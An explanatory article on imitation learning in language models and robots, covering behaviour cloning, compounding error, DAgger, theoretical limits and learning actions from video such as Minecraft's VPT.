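# Imitation learning in current AI systems and whether it could reach human-level thought

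## What imitation learning is and what "human-level thought" could mean

Imitation learning is a family of machine-learning methods that train a system to copy the recorded behaviour of a demonstrator, usually a person but sometimes another program. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get their first and largest stage of training this way, and it is the main way engineers teach robots to handle objects. The usual contrast is with reinforcement learning, in which a system acts, receives a score for the result and adjusts to score higher. An imitator is scored only on how closely it matches the demonstrator.

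Imitation learning is attractive in practice because it is often easy to show a robot how to do something, such as grasp an object, but hard to write down a score that captures doing it well. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists applications from a self-driving vehicle in 1988 and helicopter flight in 2004 to present-day text generation. Whether the same kind of training could produce human-level thought is a much newer question, and people who argue about it often disagree on what would count as human-level thought.

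### The basic terms

Suppose an engineer wants a household robot to make tea and records a person making it thirty times. The *state* is the situation at a given moment, including how full the kettle is, where the cup is, and whether the teabag is in. An *action* is something the person does, such as pressing the switch or tilting the kettle. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions, from empty kettle to full cup, and a *demonstration* is a trajectory recorded for training. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics textbook, attaches a context to each demonstration, such as the instruction "strong, no milk".

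A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The tea-maker has one, although nobody can observe it directly. While the bag steeps, she might add the milk straight away seven times in ten and wait the other three. The learner's policy is an estimate of hers. Foster and colleagues stress that the expert's policy is arbitrary and need not be optimal, so if she overfills the cup, a faithful imitator overfills it too. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025) note in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* that designers do not generally intend an imitator to outperform its expert, though some methods add mechanisms for doing so.

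The simplest method is *behaviour cloning*, which trains a network to predict the action the demonstrator took in each recorded state. Imitation learning also includes *learning from observation*, where the learner gets the sequence of states, typically on video, without the actions that caused them. A third method, *inverse reinforcement learning*, infers a reward that would explain the demonstrator's choices and then trains a policy to maximize it.

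*Distillation*, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is closely related to imitation learning. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish the two. In their example of a car at a crossroads, an imitator learns only from the choice "turn right", whereas a student in distillation learns from the teacher's confidence in each option, such as 80% right and 20% left. Language-model developers also use the word more loosely for training on text that a teacher model wrote, which is behaviour cloning with a model as the demonstrator.

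### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Its basic training task is to predict the next token of a document from the tokens before it. Put in the terms above, the text so far is the state, the next token is the action, the document is the trajectory and whoever wrote it is the demonstrator. The likeness is exact at the level of the mathematics: Rohatgi and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, show that the next-token objective is a special case of behaviour cloning with the logarithmic loss, or *log-loss*. Writing π(a | s) for the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, the loss on one trajectory is

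loss = −[log π(a₁ | s₁) + log π(a₂ | s₂) + … + log π(a_H | s_H)]

where H is the number of actions. Take the three-token text "Boil the water". The first token has no text before it, so developers put a special start marker in front, as *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, explains. Say the model gives "Boil" a probability of 0.02 after the marker, "the" a probability of 0.5 after "Boil", and "water" 0.8 after "Boil the". With natural logarithms the three terms are 3.91, 0.69 and 0.22. They add up to 4.83, an average of 1.61 per token, which is what a model would score if it gave every correct token a one-in-five chance.

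Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce this loss over trillions of tokens. Doubling the probability of "Boil" would cut the total by 0.69, while making "water" a certainty would cut it by only 0.22, so the loss can fall most where the model gave the actual word a low probability. Giving zero probability to something a person did write would make the loss infinite, so the model has to give some probability to every continuation that people produce. The loss does not measure whether the sentence is true or whether following it would make drinkable tea.

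Despite this match in form, imitating text differs from imitating physical actions in two ways. First, the result of an action in a kitchen depends on the physical world, where switching on a kettle may boil the water or trip the fuse, whereas the next state of a document is always the old text plus one more token. Second, the writer of a recipe acted on information that never reached the page, such as the taste of her last attempt and the sentence she deleted, and the model has to predict her words without it.

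### The stages of training

Companies at the frontier publish little about how they train their models. A fuller record comes from the K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six open language models built at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest went through these stages, in this order:

| Stage | Training material | What the training favours | Imitation? |
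|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature | A high probability for the actual next token | Yes |
| Mid-training | About 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen text, including long documents and records of software agents at work | The same | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | Tasks in five domains, among them search, tool use and scientific reasoning | A high score from an automatic verifier that checks the outcome | No |
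| Supervised fine-tuning | Demonstrations, about 330 billion tokens | A high probability for the demonstrated next token | Yes |

Pretraining took most of the computation. It produces a *base model*, which continues text fluently but has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. In the last two stages, which the team calls post-training, reinforcement learning ran for 4.7 days and fine-tuning for 8.6. The team did somewhat more reinforcement learning than those figures show, because it trained a separate copy of the model for each domain in parallel and then merged the copies. Other developers order the stages differently, often with fine-tuning first.

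Beren Millidge gives a reason for mid-training in *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026). Ordinary web text contains few examples of people working through long tasks with tools, so a model fresh from pretraining would fail nearly every such task. When every attempt fails, reinforcement learning has no successes to reinforce. Developers therefore first train the model to imitate records of this kind of work, until it succeeds some of the time.

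"Imitation" in the table can also mean imitation of text produced by models. The K2 pipelines produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens for pretraining, which models wrote or rewrote. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and lists synthetic text among the types, without giving its share. Much of this synthetic text derives indirectly from human writing, but a model trained on it directly imitates a program's output.

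Anthropic's summary also lists preference data, which records people's or models' choices between possible answers. Reinforcement learning on such data is not imitation as defined here, because the model produces the behaviour itself and the judge only evaluates it. The two methods can overlap, since a model may imitate reasoning that another model first learned through reinforcement learning.

Robot training relies on the same loss. In *teleoperation*, a person steers the robot by remote control while the machine logs its camera images and the commands it receives. Behaviour cloning then minimises the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated actions, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). This is the tea calculation with motor commands in place of tokens. The survey's example of what demonstrations can convey is how firmly to grip a wet cup, which few people could express as a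 formula. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (2025) classes two well-known systems, Nvidia's GR00T N1 and Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, as behaviour cloning that needs a label for every action. Video of people doing housework is far easier to get than teleoperated runs, but it contains no motor commands, so developers have to get the action labels some other way. Another weakness of cloned policies is that a small error, such as a misaligned grasp, can put the robot in a state that no demonstration covered.

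### Whether frontier models are still imitators

Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers now takes up a large part of the public discussion of language models. Steven Byrnes, in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), grants that it matters a great deal in practice but argues that imitation matters far more. He disagrees with observers who think reinforcement learning has changed what these systems are.

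Byrnes's first argument is that reinforcement learning provides far less information than pretraining. In pretraining, a model gets a correction on every token, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write hundreds of thousands of tokens and get back a single pass or fail, which is at most one bit. Toby Ord, writing for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, estimates the difference at roughly a factor of a million per unit of computation. On that basis, Byrnes suggests that reinforcement learning might supply only 0.01% of the information even if it used half of all training compute.

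Information counted this way is a poor measure of importance, though. Ord cautions that his figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and it may learn less. Millidge adds that some bits are more valuable than others. Most of what pretraining teaches is irrelevant to any given task, whereas the one bit reinforcement learning provides at the end of an attempt is about exactly what the developer wants, and he reports strong gains from as few as ten training steps. But he agrees with Byrnes that reinforcement learning could not teach a language from scratch, and that it works on language models because imitation has already brought them close to the right behavior.

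Byrnes also points to the *chain of thought*, the text a model writes before its answer. Reinforcement learning usually scores only the answer, so he would expect a model heavily reshaped by it to drift into gibberish that happens to work, but what models write is still mostly readable. This evidence is weaker because, as one commenter objected, readable text is little evidence of how much training has changed the computation between tokens. Byrnes replied with a narrower claim, that reinforcement learning cannot have *totally* transformed a model whose reasoning people can still follow.

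Recent improvements are evidence for the other side. SemiAnalysis, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claims that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of gains therefore came only from post-training and more reinforcement learning. SemiAnalysis is an industry newsletter, and OpenAI has not published the details needed to check this claim. Reinforcement learning's share of compute is also uncertain. Byrnes repeats a guess of 20% but allows that it could exceed half. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in November 2025 that companies were using more compute for reinforcement learning than for pretraining, but *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025) notes that he was going by what people say on Twitter.

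These claims conflict less than they seem to because they address different questions. Byrnes is asking how a network that starts out able to do nothing gets its abilities, and imitation seems to be the right answer. SemiAnalysis is asking why each new model beats the one before, which imitation seems to explain only very incompletely.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, uses "imitation" as a criticism. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models mimic people who have a model of the world but have none themselves. He argued that the next-token loss only compares a model's output with what someone did say and doesn't define a right thing to say, so the model has no goal and no way to find out that it was wrong. Patel answered that imitation gives a model reasonable first attempts, which it can then improve by trial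 and error. He cited mathematics to show that this works, and Sutton conceded that a system searching for a proof does in some way have a goal. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton*, a written response, is harsher and accuses Sutton of ruling out abilities by definition when people can point to models using them.

### Four standards for "human-level thought"

In the exchange over readable reasoning, Byrnes allowed that language models may compute their outputs differently from people while the outputs still follow the human pattern. That difference won't bother someone who cares about outputs, but it may seem to concede the whole question if what matters is thinking. The phrase "human-level thought" can refer to at least four standards.

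One standard is *behaviour*, which a system meets if a judge cannot tell it from a person. Training with log-loss targets this standard most directly, because a model whose probabilities matched people's exactly would write as they do, mistakes included. The standard is harder to meet in longer tests. Passing for human in a five-minute chat is a modest feat, but doing so for a year in the same job would be much harder.

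*Competence* is the ability to solve new problems that people can solve, by any means. The problems must be new because a model trained on most of the internet may simply recall the answers to old ones. A competent system can still be obviously a machine, for instance if it answers faster than anyone could type.

A system meets the *process* standard if its internal steps resemble the steps in a person's head. Matching answers cannot establish this, because a pocket calculator adds as well as an accountant but uses different steps. Researchers have to look inside the network or compare its errors with those people make.

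*Learning* concerns what happens after training ends. People pick up and retain new skills and concepts throughout their lives. To meet this standard, a system would have to do the same while in use, which researchers call *continual learning*.

An example from the Patel interview shows how two of these standards differ. Language models had reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the strongest school-age mathematicians that sets fresh problems every year. That meets the standard of competence within contest mathematics. Yet Patel treated it as agreed that such models do not learn on the job as people do. The developer normally freezes a model's weights before release, so finding a method for one problem does not change the weights the model uses on the next.

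Patel pointed out that a model can notice a mistake in the middle of a solution and start again, which is a kind of learning from the text in its input. This learning lasts only as long as the text stays in the input. Sutton thought the models' success in mathematics was a poor guide to anything else, because working out a proof is a matter of computation, while facts about the physical world have to be learned from experience. Patel found it odd that models can do mathematics, which hardly any animal can do, but lack continual learning, which every mammal is capable of.

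## Copying actions and how small errors grow

Behaviour cloning treats imitation as ordinary supervised prediction. An engineer splits the demonstrations into pairs of a state and the action taken in it, pools the pairs, and trains a network to predict the action from the state. Some robot policies are trained with the squared difference between the predicted and recorded motor commands instead of log-loss. After training, the network takes control. It outputs an action for the current state, receives the resulting state, and repeats this until the task is over.

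The demonstrator's actions produced every state in the training data, but once the network is in control, its own actions determine which states it encounters. Supervised learning offers guarantees only for test cases from the same source as the training cases. If the tea robot sets the cup down two centimetres too far to the left, the water misses it, and none of the thirty recordings shows a wet worktop. The network still has to output an action, but that action is close to a guess, and a bad guess leads to a state even less like those in the recordings. Researchers call this growth of small errors *compounding error*.

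### What a 1% slip rate costs

Suppose a learner performs a 100-step task and, while in states the demonstrator would have visited, picks a wrong action 1% of the time, independently at each step. A step counts as lost if the learner picks a wrong action on it or is already off the demonstrator's path. A learner that returns to the path immediately after each error loses only the steps where it made an error, which is 100 × 0.01 = 1 step on average.

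For a learner that never gets back, everything depends on when the first slip comes. The chance that it comes at step t is 0.01 × 0.99^(t−1), and it costs that step and all the later ones, 101 − t in total. In general, for slip rate ε and task length H,

expected loss = Σ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) (H − t + 1), summed over t = 1 to H

With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, this comes to 37 steps. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, use the same argument to explain why the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. The chance that the learner is already lost at step t is about tε while that chance is small. Adding it up over the task gives ε(1 + 2 + … + H), or roughly εH²/2. The square arises because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make an error and leaves more steps to lose after each one.

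| Task length | Steps lost if the learner never recovers | Steps lost if it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 |

Lengthening the task from 10 steps to 20 nearly quadruples the loss in the middle column. On long tasks the growth flattens, because a learner cannot lose more steps than the task has.

Recovery matters more than accuracy here. If the learner that never recovers slipped half as often, it would still lose about 22 steps in 100, while a learner that slips on 1% of steps but takes five steps to recover loses only about 5.

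### DAgger: labelling the learner's own mistakes

More demonstrations do not always fix this. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a simple controller on a person's laps to steer a kart in the video game Super Tux Kart from the screen image. The track floats in space, so the kart can fall off. The cloned controller kept falling off just as often however many laps it learned from, because the person's laps were nearly all alike and did not show how to recover from a mistake.

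The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state. The planner always jumped well before it reached an obstacle. The cloned controller often ended up pressed against one and stayed stuck there, because the demonstrations did not cover that position.

The remedy that Ross and his co-authors proposed is *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation, which collects data in the states that the learner reaches. In its simplest form it works like this:

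1. Train a policy by behaviour cloning on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let that policy act, and record the states it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the labelled states to all the earlier data and train a new policy on the whole set.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the policy that performs best.

Each round on the kart track added one lap of data, or about 1,000 labelled images. After five rounds the kart almost never fell off, and after fifteen it never did. In Mario, the simple version travelled an average of 2,980 units in stages roughly 4,200 to 4,300 units long. A variant in which the expert sometimes took over in the early rounds averaged 3,030. Ross and colleagues suspect that without this help the learner filled its early data with examples of being stuck in the same place.

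They also prove that, given enough rounds, the extra cost compared with the expert grows as uHε instead of H²ε, apart from a small constant. Here ε is the slip rate in the states the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to the task's length. If the learner drops the cup, the expert cannot recover either, so u can be as large as H, and the growth is then quadratic again.

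DAgger also needs an expert to be available in every round of training. Foster and colleagues note that this is often hard or impossible to arrange, and that cloning from a fixed set of recordings remains the dominant method in practice.

### Whether any algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth

Ross and Bagnell's early example of quadratic loss showed only that a policy with slip rate ε *can* do that badly. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behaviour cloning solves the same example perfectly after one demonstration. They therefore asked how well any algorithm could do with N demonstrations of a task H steps long, in a world with a finite number S of states. Behaviour cloning of a deterministic expert loses at most on the order of SH²/N, and they prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. If the task doubles in length, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations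 to keep its loss the same.

Rajaraman and colleagues' lower bound holds even if the learner can act and consult the expert throughout N episodes, as DAgger does. Some states remain unvisited after N episodes, and in those states the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor where any action leads. They construct a world in which reaching such a state leads to compounding errors. This worst case is compatible with the kart result because consulting the expert helps when the learner can recover from mistakes, and a worst case can make recovery impossible.

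Errors can grow more slowly if the learner knows exactly how the world responds to actions, for instance from an accurate simulator. It can then copy the expert in the states that the demonstrations cover and, in other states, choose actions that keep its behaviour statistically close to the expert's. For a deterministic expert, Rajaraman and colleagues show that the loss then grows no faster than H^(3/2), where H is the number of steps in the task.

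The quadratic bound also depends on how much there is to learn. In the setting of Rajaraman and colleagues the expert may follow a different rule at every time step, so a longer task means more rules. A transformer, the type of network behind language models, uses the same weights at every position. For policies that share parameters in this way, and for a deterministic expert, Foster and colleagues prove that behaviour cloning with log-loss falls short of the expert's reward by at most

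8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. Here n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of candidate policies the learner chooses among, and R is the largest total reward one run can earn. The length H does not appear. With a million candidates, 1,000 demonstrations, R = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.14, whether the task takes 100 steps or 10,000.

The dependence on length disappears only under these conditions:

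- The candidates include the expert's exact policy.
- The set of candidates does not have to grow as the task gets longer, which is where parameter sharing comes in.
- The total reward has a fixed ceiling, as when a run simply passes or fails. If every step earns its own reward, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to length.

This result is compatible with the 37 lost steps, because that example held the slip rate per step fixed. Log-loss adds up over a whole trajectory, so minimising it fits the probabilities of entire runs, and the proof bounds the share of runs in which the learner departs from the expert at all. The two visit the same states until the first departure, so good behaviour on the expert's states is enough to keep that share low. The learner's behaviour after a slip hardly matters, because a ruined run can lose at most R. The learner with a 1% slip rate departs from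 the expert in 63% of its 100-step runs. A learner that met the conditions and had enough demonstrations would depart in few runs, whatever their length, so its slips would have to become rarer per step on longer tasks or be concentrated in a few bad runs.

The guarantee is weaker for experts who are not deterministic, such as a person who phrases the same thought differently each time. With n demonstrations, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n rather than 1/n. The error still doesn't depend on the length of the task if the total reward has a ceiling. If every step earns a reward, however, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with H², where H is the number of steps.

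Foster and colleagues also prove that consulting the expert brings no general improvement under these conditions, though it can help in particular cases. In one of their two-step examples, the expert's behaviour at the first step is very hard to predict, but a simple action at the second repairs any mistake. DAgger can learn the repair without learning the first step, whereas a learner with only recordings has to learn the first step.

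In their experiments, each imitator had the same architecture as its expert, so the candidate policies included the expert's. As the task grew from 50 steps to 500, the imitator's shortfall relative to the expert stayed about the same for a simulated walking figure and shrank slightly in the Atari game Beamrider.

### When actions are continuous

A learner choosing among tokens or buttons can match the expert's choice exactly, but a robot's steering angles and joint commands are continuous, so the learner will be slightly off at almost every step. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is far faster than quadratically. For example, an error of 0.1 millimetres that grows by 10% per step reaches about 1.4 metres after 100 steps.

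The proof uses systems that look safe. They are *exponentially stable*, meaning that any disturbance fades exponentially fast, both when nobody intervenes and when the expert is in control. The danger comes from the learner's own corrections. Suppose the demonstrations fit two possible worlds, each with its own expert, and the learner can't tell from them which world is real. Each expert's corrections stabilise its own world but destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match the demonstrated actions. So the learner has to adopt some pattern of correction, and in one of the worlds that pattern amplifies errors.

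Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a difficult system of this kind. Sending it random commands or none at all gave larger errors at first, but these did not accumulate. Both approaches eventually did better than every policy that had learned from the expert.

The proof covers policies that respond smoothly to the current state alone, with or without a fixed kind of random noise added. It applies to any algorithm that learns from the recordings without further interaction, but it describes a worst case. The walking figure in the experiments of Foster and colleagues also has continuous actions, and its imitator did not get worse over longer runs. If the system itself is unstable, however, Simchowitz and colleagues show that in some cases no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in error using the expert's trajectories alone.

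Robotics engineers had already adopted some techniques that the proof's assumptions exclude. One is *action chunking*, in which the policy observes the state, then executes a sequence of several actions before observing again. It is odd that this helps, since control engineers traditionally warn against acting without feedback. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, explain the benefit by stability. In a stable system, disturbances fade while the policy is not observing, which interrupts the loop in which each faulty correction leads to a larger one. They prove that with long enough chunks, which can still be fairly short, the error over a whole run is at most a constant multiple of the error on the expert's own states, whatever the length of the task.

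On a simulated task in which a robot arm hangs up a tool, executing slightly longer chunks of actions greatly raised the success rate. Predicting a long sequence but executing only its first action did not bring the same benefit. Chunking suited the arm because the policy only chose target positions and a fast low-level controller moved the hand to them, which made the system stable. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot without such a controller, chunking severely hurt performance.

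For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend randomly disturbing the expert's commands during some demonstrations, so that the expert has to keep recovering. The engineer records the action the expert intended, not the disturbed one the machine carried out, and trains the imitator on a mixture of disturbed and undisturbed runs. For smooth systems that the expert can keep stable, Zhang and colleagues prove that the error over a run, relative to the error on the training mixture, grows at most in proportion to the run's length. On HalfCheetah, this method did about as well as DAgger, although the expert never saw the learner act. Recording the disturbed commands as the correct answers ruined performance.

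So a learner needs to see examples of recovering from mistakes, but an expert can sometimes provide them without watching it fail. Zhang and colleagues caution that adding random noise may be undesirable for robots doing very delicate work, and they leave open how much more it would help to consult the expert repeatedly.

### Whether errors in generated text must compound

A language model reads its own earlier output, so long written reasoning might suffer from the same problem. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* cites the AI researcher Yann LeCun among those who have speculated that compounding error is a fundamental limitation. The simplest argument is that if each token is wrong with probability ε, and one wrong token spoils the answer, then an answer of H tokens is right with probability (1 − ε)^H. At a 1% error rate, that is 37% for 100 tokens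 and about 4 in 100,000 for 1,000 tokens.

The multiplication is correct for a model that makes errors independently at a fixed rate and never recovers, but it is doubtful that real models behave this way. Without recovery, the models that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad would have needed an error rate below about 0.014% per token to have an even chance of completing a 5,000-token solution without an error. We can't tell from the medals alone whether the models make errors that rarely or correct the ones they make, but either would refute the claim that long texts must go wrong.

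If a model can repair its mistakes and only the final answer counts, the length of the text has almost no effect. Suppose a model goes wrong at 1% of steps, and once it has gone wrong it has a 10% chance at each step of noticing and fixing the mistake. In the long run it spends a share ε/(ε + r) of its steps in error, where ε is the chance of going wrong and r is the chance of repair. Here that share is about 9%, so the chance that the text ends in error is also about 9%, whether it has 100 steps or 10,000.

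A kart that steers back to the middle of the road is as well off as if it had never swerved, but a model's mistaken line stays in the document, where it can influence every later token. To recover, the model has to write that the line was wrong and continue from a corrected version. Still, a wrong line in a draft proof rarely puts the right answer out of reach. In DAgger's terms, u is usually small when the model is free to revise before it commits to an answer. It is large when each token is final, or when the model is an agent whose text triggers actions such as deleting a file.

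A model that learns by imitation needs examples of how to correct mistakes, and polished writing contains few of them. Published proofs usually leave out the false starts, so a model trained on them, like one trained to copy the Mario planner, which never gets stuck, doesn't see how to recover. Written reasoning that keeps the mistakes and their corrections would supply the missing examples. Reinforcement learning can also help because it trains the model on its own attempts, as DAgger does, but uses a score instead of an expert's label.

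How much small errors grow depends on the task. Ross and colleagues trained a program to read handwritten words letter by letter, using its previous guess as a clue to the next letter. Training it with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger, which exposes it to its own wrong guesses, raised this only to 85.5%. A wrong guess did limited damage because the program still had the image of the next letter.

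Foster and colleagues found that errors grew more seriously when they trained small transformers to complete strings of brackets so that every bracket closed in the right order. The imitator failed more often on longer strings, even though it shared parameters across positions. They attribute this to their second condition, because longer strings need a more complex expert. They report that a rough measure of the expert network's complexity did rise with length. The imitator also cannot recover from a mistake in this task, since one wrong closing bracket makes the whole string invalid.

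For ordinary language, the condition most likely to fail is that the candidates include the expert's exact policy. A network of limited size cannot be expected to reproduce the distribution of all text on the internet, and a small student model may be unable to match a large teacher. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs* examines this case by measuring the distance between the model's distribution over whole texts and the true one. Let ε² now be the squared distance for the best model the network could represent, rather than a slip rate. Next-token training may still settle on a model whose squared distance grows with text length H, like ε²H, until it reaches a ceiling. If ε² is 0.0001, the squared distance for texts of 1,000 tokens can be on the order of 0.1.

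This can happen, for example, because log-loss gives an infinite penalty to a model that assigns zero probability to a token that then appears. Suppose a model writes exactly as people do, except that it never produces one rare phrase. Its loss becomes infinite at the first document containing that phrase, so training may select a much worse model that gives every phrase some probability. The paper shows that errors can grow with length even when no model assigns such extreme probabilities.

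Better training could in principle avoid this growth, because the data contain enough information to get within a constant factor of the best model at any length. But the known method is computationally impractical. The paper also proves that every objective that sums a loss over tokens, including those used by DAgger-style methods, has a worst case in which the factor grows in proportion to H. For a simplified class of language models, it shows that no efficient algorithm can do very much better, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

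These results support the worry that errors compound, but less strongly than the multiplication suggests. The growth they establish is proportional to length, not exponential, and a more capable network can offset it by making ε² smaller. They also concern how closely a model's texts match the distribution of human ones, which is the standard of behaviour, not competence. A small distance between the two distributions guarantees that the model's answers are nearly as good as the demonstrators', but the answers can still be good when the distance is large, because a model can make unusual mistakes, fix them and finish with a correct proof.

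Mistakes that a model cannot recognise are a bigger threat to long reasoning than those it can. In the earlier calculation, if the chance of correcting an error falls from 10% per step to 0.1%, the chance that a long text ends in error rises from 9% to 91%. A false belief learned from training data could have this effect, because rereading the argument would not expose it.

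## Learning from video when the actions are not recorded

Online video offers far more demonstrations than any laboratory could collect, but it lacks the actions that behaviour cloning copies. A full recording alternates states and actions (s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, s₂, ...), while a video keeps only the states (s₀, s₁, s₂, ...). If the tea robot watched a video of someone making tea, it would see the kettle rise, tilt and come down, but it would not get any commands for its own joints.

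A camera also misses part of the state. It shows fingers closing round a cup but not how hard they press, and a full kettle looks much like an empty one although it takes more force to lift. The video doesn't show what the person was trying to achieve either.

A further obstacle is that the demonstrator's body can differ from the robot's. In their survey *Learning from Observation*, Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that a robot with a low speed limit cannot copy a fast one action by action. A human demonstrator's commands go to muscles, which the robot does not have. Every method therefore needs a source other than the video to learn how visible changes relate to the robot's own commands, and the methods differ mainly in which source they use.

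### Inferring the missing actions

An *inverse dynamics model* estimates which action took place between two states. It gives P(a | s, s′), the probability of action a given the state s before it and the state s′ after it. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, used such a model to fill in the missing labels:

1. The robot acts at random and records the state before each action, the action, and the state after it.
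2. A network learns to predict the action from the two states.
3. The network takes each pair of successive states in the demonstration, and its most probable action becomes the label.
4. The robot learns a policy from the labelled demonstration by behaviour cloning.
5. If further practice is possible, the robot runs this policy, adds the new records to the old ones and repeats from step 2.

The first two steps do not depend on the task, so the same inverse model works for many demonstrations. To keep it general, Torabi and colleagues give it only the part of the state that describes the robot itself, such as its joint angles. They took the idea from people, who never see a demonstrator's muscle signals but know from long experience how their own bodies move.

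If an elbow joint moves from 30 to 32 degrees between two frames, the model can use the robot's own records to find the command that produces that movement. But when a hand presses on a lid that is already shut, the states before and after look the same whether it presses lightly or hard, so the model cannot recover the force from them, however much data it has.

Random practice is also a poor source of examples, because a robot moving its arm at random will rarely grasp a cup. *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (2020) tested the repeated version of the method on simulated bodies, both under the demonstrator's conditions and with gravity, density or friction changed. The method learned a high-scoring policy in only two of the settings. That paper was promoting a rival method, but Burnwal and colleagues also criticise the large amount of exploration that the inverse model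 needs.

### Labelling 70,000 hours of Minecraft

In OpenAI's *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) replaced random practice with human play. They paid contractors to play the building game Minecraft while software logged their key presses and mouse movements. An inverse dynamics model trained on 1,962 hours of this play correctly predicted 90.6% of key presses in recordings it had not seen and accounted for 97% of the variance in mouse movement. The team then collected about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video from the web, filtered it to about 70,000 usable hours, and used the model to label the actions in them. They trained a network with half a billion weights on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

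The inverse model needed so few labelled hours because its input includes the frames after an action as well as those before it. To predict that a player is about to open a chest, a cloned policy has to infer what the player wants, whereas the inverse model is given the next frame, where the lid opens, and only has to identify which button opens it. Baker and colleagues found the inverse model about a hundred times more data-efficient than a cloned policy trained on the same recordings. Gains for the final policy levelled off at around 100 labelled hours, which suggests that most of the 1,962 were unnecessary. Recording actions for all 70,000 hours would have cost millions of dollars.

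The cloned network chopped down trees, swam, hunted animals and sometimes built a crafting table, which players need for most tools. It made 0.19 tables per hour of play, while the contractors made 5.44. After further cloning on recordings of contractors building a house, it made tables 213 times as often and began to make stone tools.

Reinforcement learning brought the largest improvement. Baker and colleagues rewarded the network for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, and it then made one in 2.5% of ten-minute games. People with the same goal made one in 12% of games, although the network made an iron pickaxe more often than they did (over 80% against 57%). A network that began reinforcement learning without the video training never learned to collect wood reliably. Collecting a single log takes 60 attack actions in a row, and a player who chose at random whether to attack at each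 step would succeed about once in 10¹⁸ attempts. Imitation from video let the network reach its first rewards, much as mid-training does for language models.

However, Minecraft avoids the hardest part of the problem because the network used the same controls as human players, a keyboard and mouse. It could therefore execute any key press that the inverse model inferred. A robot watching human hands does not share controls with the person it watches.

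### Inventing a code for the action

Another approach is to give each change between frames a made-up label, called a *latent action*, and find out later which real action it corresponds to. Schmidt and Jiang's *Learning to Act without Actions* (2023) does this with a method called LAPO, which trains two networks together. An inverse model receives two successive frames and outputs a short code. A forward model receives the first frame and the code and predicts the second frame. Because the forward model already has the first frame, the code is most useful if it describes what changed, which in a game is often the result of the player's last button press.

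A policy then learns to predict the code from the current frame, which is behaviour cloning with codes in place of recorded actions. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (Lachapelle, 2025) describes the last stage, which uses a much smaller labelled dataset to translate the codes into real actions. Videos of tea-making might yield one code for lifting the kettle and another for tilting it, and the robot would need some labelled examples to learn that the second code corresponds to turning its wrist.

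Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark. In all 16, the codes reflected the structure of the real controls, which LAPO had never seen. The resulting policies adapted quickly, and some surpassed the expert whose play they had learned from. But LAPO also used reinforcement learning in the games at this stage, so these scores do not measure how much LAPO learned from the video alone.

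An earlier method (Edwards and colleagues, *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, 2018) learned to translate codes into actions from a limited number of trials in the environment. It used a fixed list of codes, and Burnwal and colleagues doubt that such a list can cover large or continuous ranges of action, such as a robot's joint movements.

Good frame prediction does not guarantee useful codes. The inverse model could compress the whole second frame into the code, which would make prediction easy and reveal nothing about the action. *LAFP* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to give the inverse model the difference between the frames instead of the second frame. The code may also pick up changes that the demonstrator did not cause, such as a cat walking across the worktop. Lachapelle proves that, under certain conditions, a modified version of LAPO's objective recovers suitable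 action codes.

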